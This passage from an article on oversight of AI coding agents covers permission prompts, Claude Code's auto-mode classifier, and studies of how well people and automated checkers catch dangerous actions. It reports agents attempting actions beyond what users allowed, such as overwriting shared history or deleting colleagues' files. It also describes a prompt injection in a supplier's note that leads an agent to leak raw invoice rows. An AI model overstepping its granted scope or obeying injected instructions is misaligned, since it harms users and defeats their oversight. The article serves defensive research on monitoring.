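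Uninformative prompts can't explain most of the misses in Anthropic's test, though. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and the classifier caught 89% of them, so an expert reader, at least, had enough evidence to spot the danger. But a programmer glancing at a long line of code may need more time or knowledge to see what it does.

### Plans and single commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single requests, so they don't automatically approve whatever they see.

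A higher rate of bad plans can't fully explain the difference. If people judged plans exactly as the testers judged commands, they would reject 13.6% of bad plans and a smaller share of good ones, so even if every plan were bad, they would reject only 13.6% overall. People reviewing plans must therefore be better at spotting problems, more willing to object, or both. This again assumes that ordinary users catch bad commands at the same rate as the testers, but that rate would have to be almost three times higher to remove the gap.

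All three explanations predict a difference in this direction. Plans are more often worth changing, so people may expect to find something wrong. They usually come at the start of a piece of work, before dozens of other prompts. They also contain more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things users approve, and single-line raw commands as the least informative.

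Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another design. Sending it back takes little effort and improves the result, whereas refusing a command can stall the work. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how often people catch errors, or show that they would notice one dangerous step in a long plan. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could plant the same dangerous step in plans and in single commands, equally often and at the same points in a session.

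### Handing routine checks to a classifier

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

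In March, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. Anthropic found that in most of these misses, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite a shared project's history.

An automated permission checker does much worse when it isn't given the user's limits. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code and two rival agents on tasks such as deleting old files. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the researchers assumed the user had allowed. But 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that were not in the request or in the results the agent had seen,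 such as a rule against deleting a colleague's files.

When Yang and colleagues added the rules to the requests, Claude Code's checker missed 8% of the forbidden actions, down from 67%, and wrongly blocked 2% of the permitted ones, down from 42%. Its d', a measure of how well it distinguished forbidden actions from permitted ones, rose from about zero to more than 3, although the test included only 24 forbidden actions. Using a stronger model without adding the rules did not reliably help.

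One reason to keep people involved is that the user may be the only one who knows whose files the agent is allowed to delete. Stating such limits once, at the start of a task, seems a better use of that knowledge than answering a hundred prompts. But people may be reluctant to set limits in advance. Some of Yan's participants could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions when prompted. They blocked a smaller share of overreaching actions than people who had no rules and decided on each action individually, by about 20 percentage points.

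Another reason is that a classifier can make the remaining human checks less monotonous. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 89% of these and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. Out of 10,000 commands, it would flag about 49, including 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. Someone who checked only the flagged commands would see a dangerous one about once in every five or six prompts instead of once in a thousand. They would never see the tenth, which the classifier allowed, and they might approve some of the other nine. In another of Yan's groups, a model screened the actions first and sent all seven overreaching ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

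Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its test doesn't contradict this advice, because it measured people answering a stream of mostly routine prompts. A programmer who confirms one change to a customer database each week faces a different task and may do it much better.

### Showing the consequences of a whole workflow

Even an attentive person can't catch a problem that lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file would break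 the user's rule.

In November 2026, they proposed showing the combined consequence in the approval prompt. Separate software records what the agent actually does and traces where each file came from. The prompt repeats the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and states that the attachment contains material from the raw invoice rows. It links to the steps that support this, but the user decides whether the action violates the restriction.

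Eighty volunteers tested four versions of the prompt, with 20 people per version. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. We calculated d', which measures how well people distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones, and c, which measures their bias toward approving or rejecting requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d' | c | Median seconds |
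|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 |
| The same, with the user's restriction and a log of all steps | 68% | 13% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 76% | 14% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 |

Unsafe requests were common and sessions were short, so neither rarity nor session length can explain the differences. Better information seems to help on its own. It raised sensitivity, but it also made people more likely to refuse both safe and unsafe requests.

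Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. It is uncertain whether organising them around the consequence helped further. Doing so gave an adjusted rate of unsafe approvals 7.9 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either the log or the consequence display.

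Answering 100 prompts a day at 33 seconds each would take 55 minutes, and people would refuse about 14 harmless requests. The design therefore works better for a few important actions than for every command. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software block clear violations and sending people the cases where its evidence is incomplete. In a separate test without people, the software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and flagged the other 6 as lacking enough evidence to judge. It also raised 5 false alerts on 120 harmless cases. When the software could block actions, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacks, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104.

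When records of the agent's actions were incomplete, the software found 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. The volunteers always saw correct statements of the consequences, so Hossain and colleagues have yet to test whether people would notice a wrong one, such as a prompt that describes a file of raw invoice rows as containing only totals.
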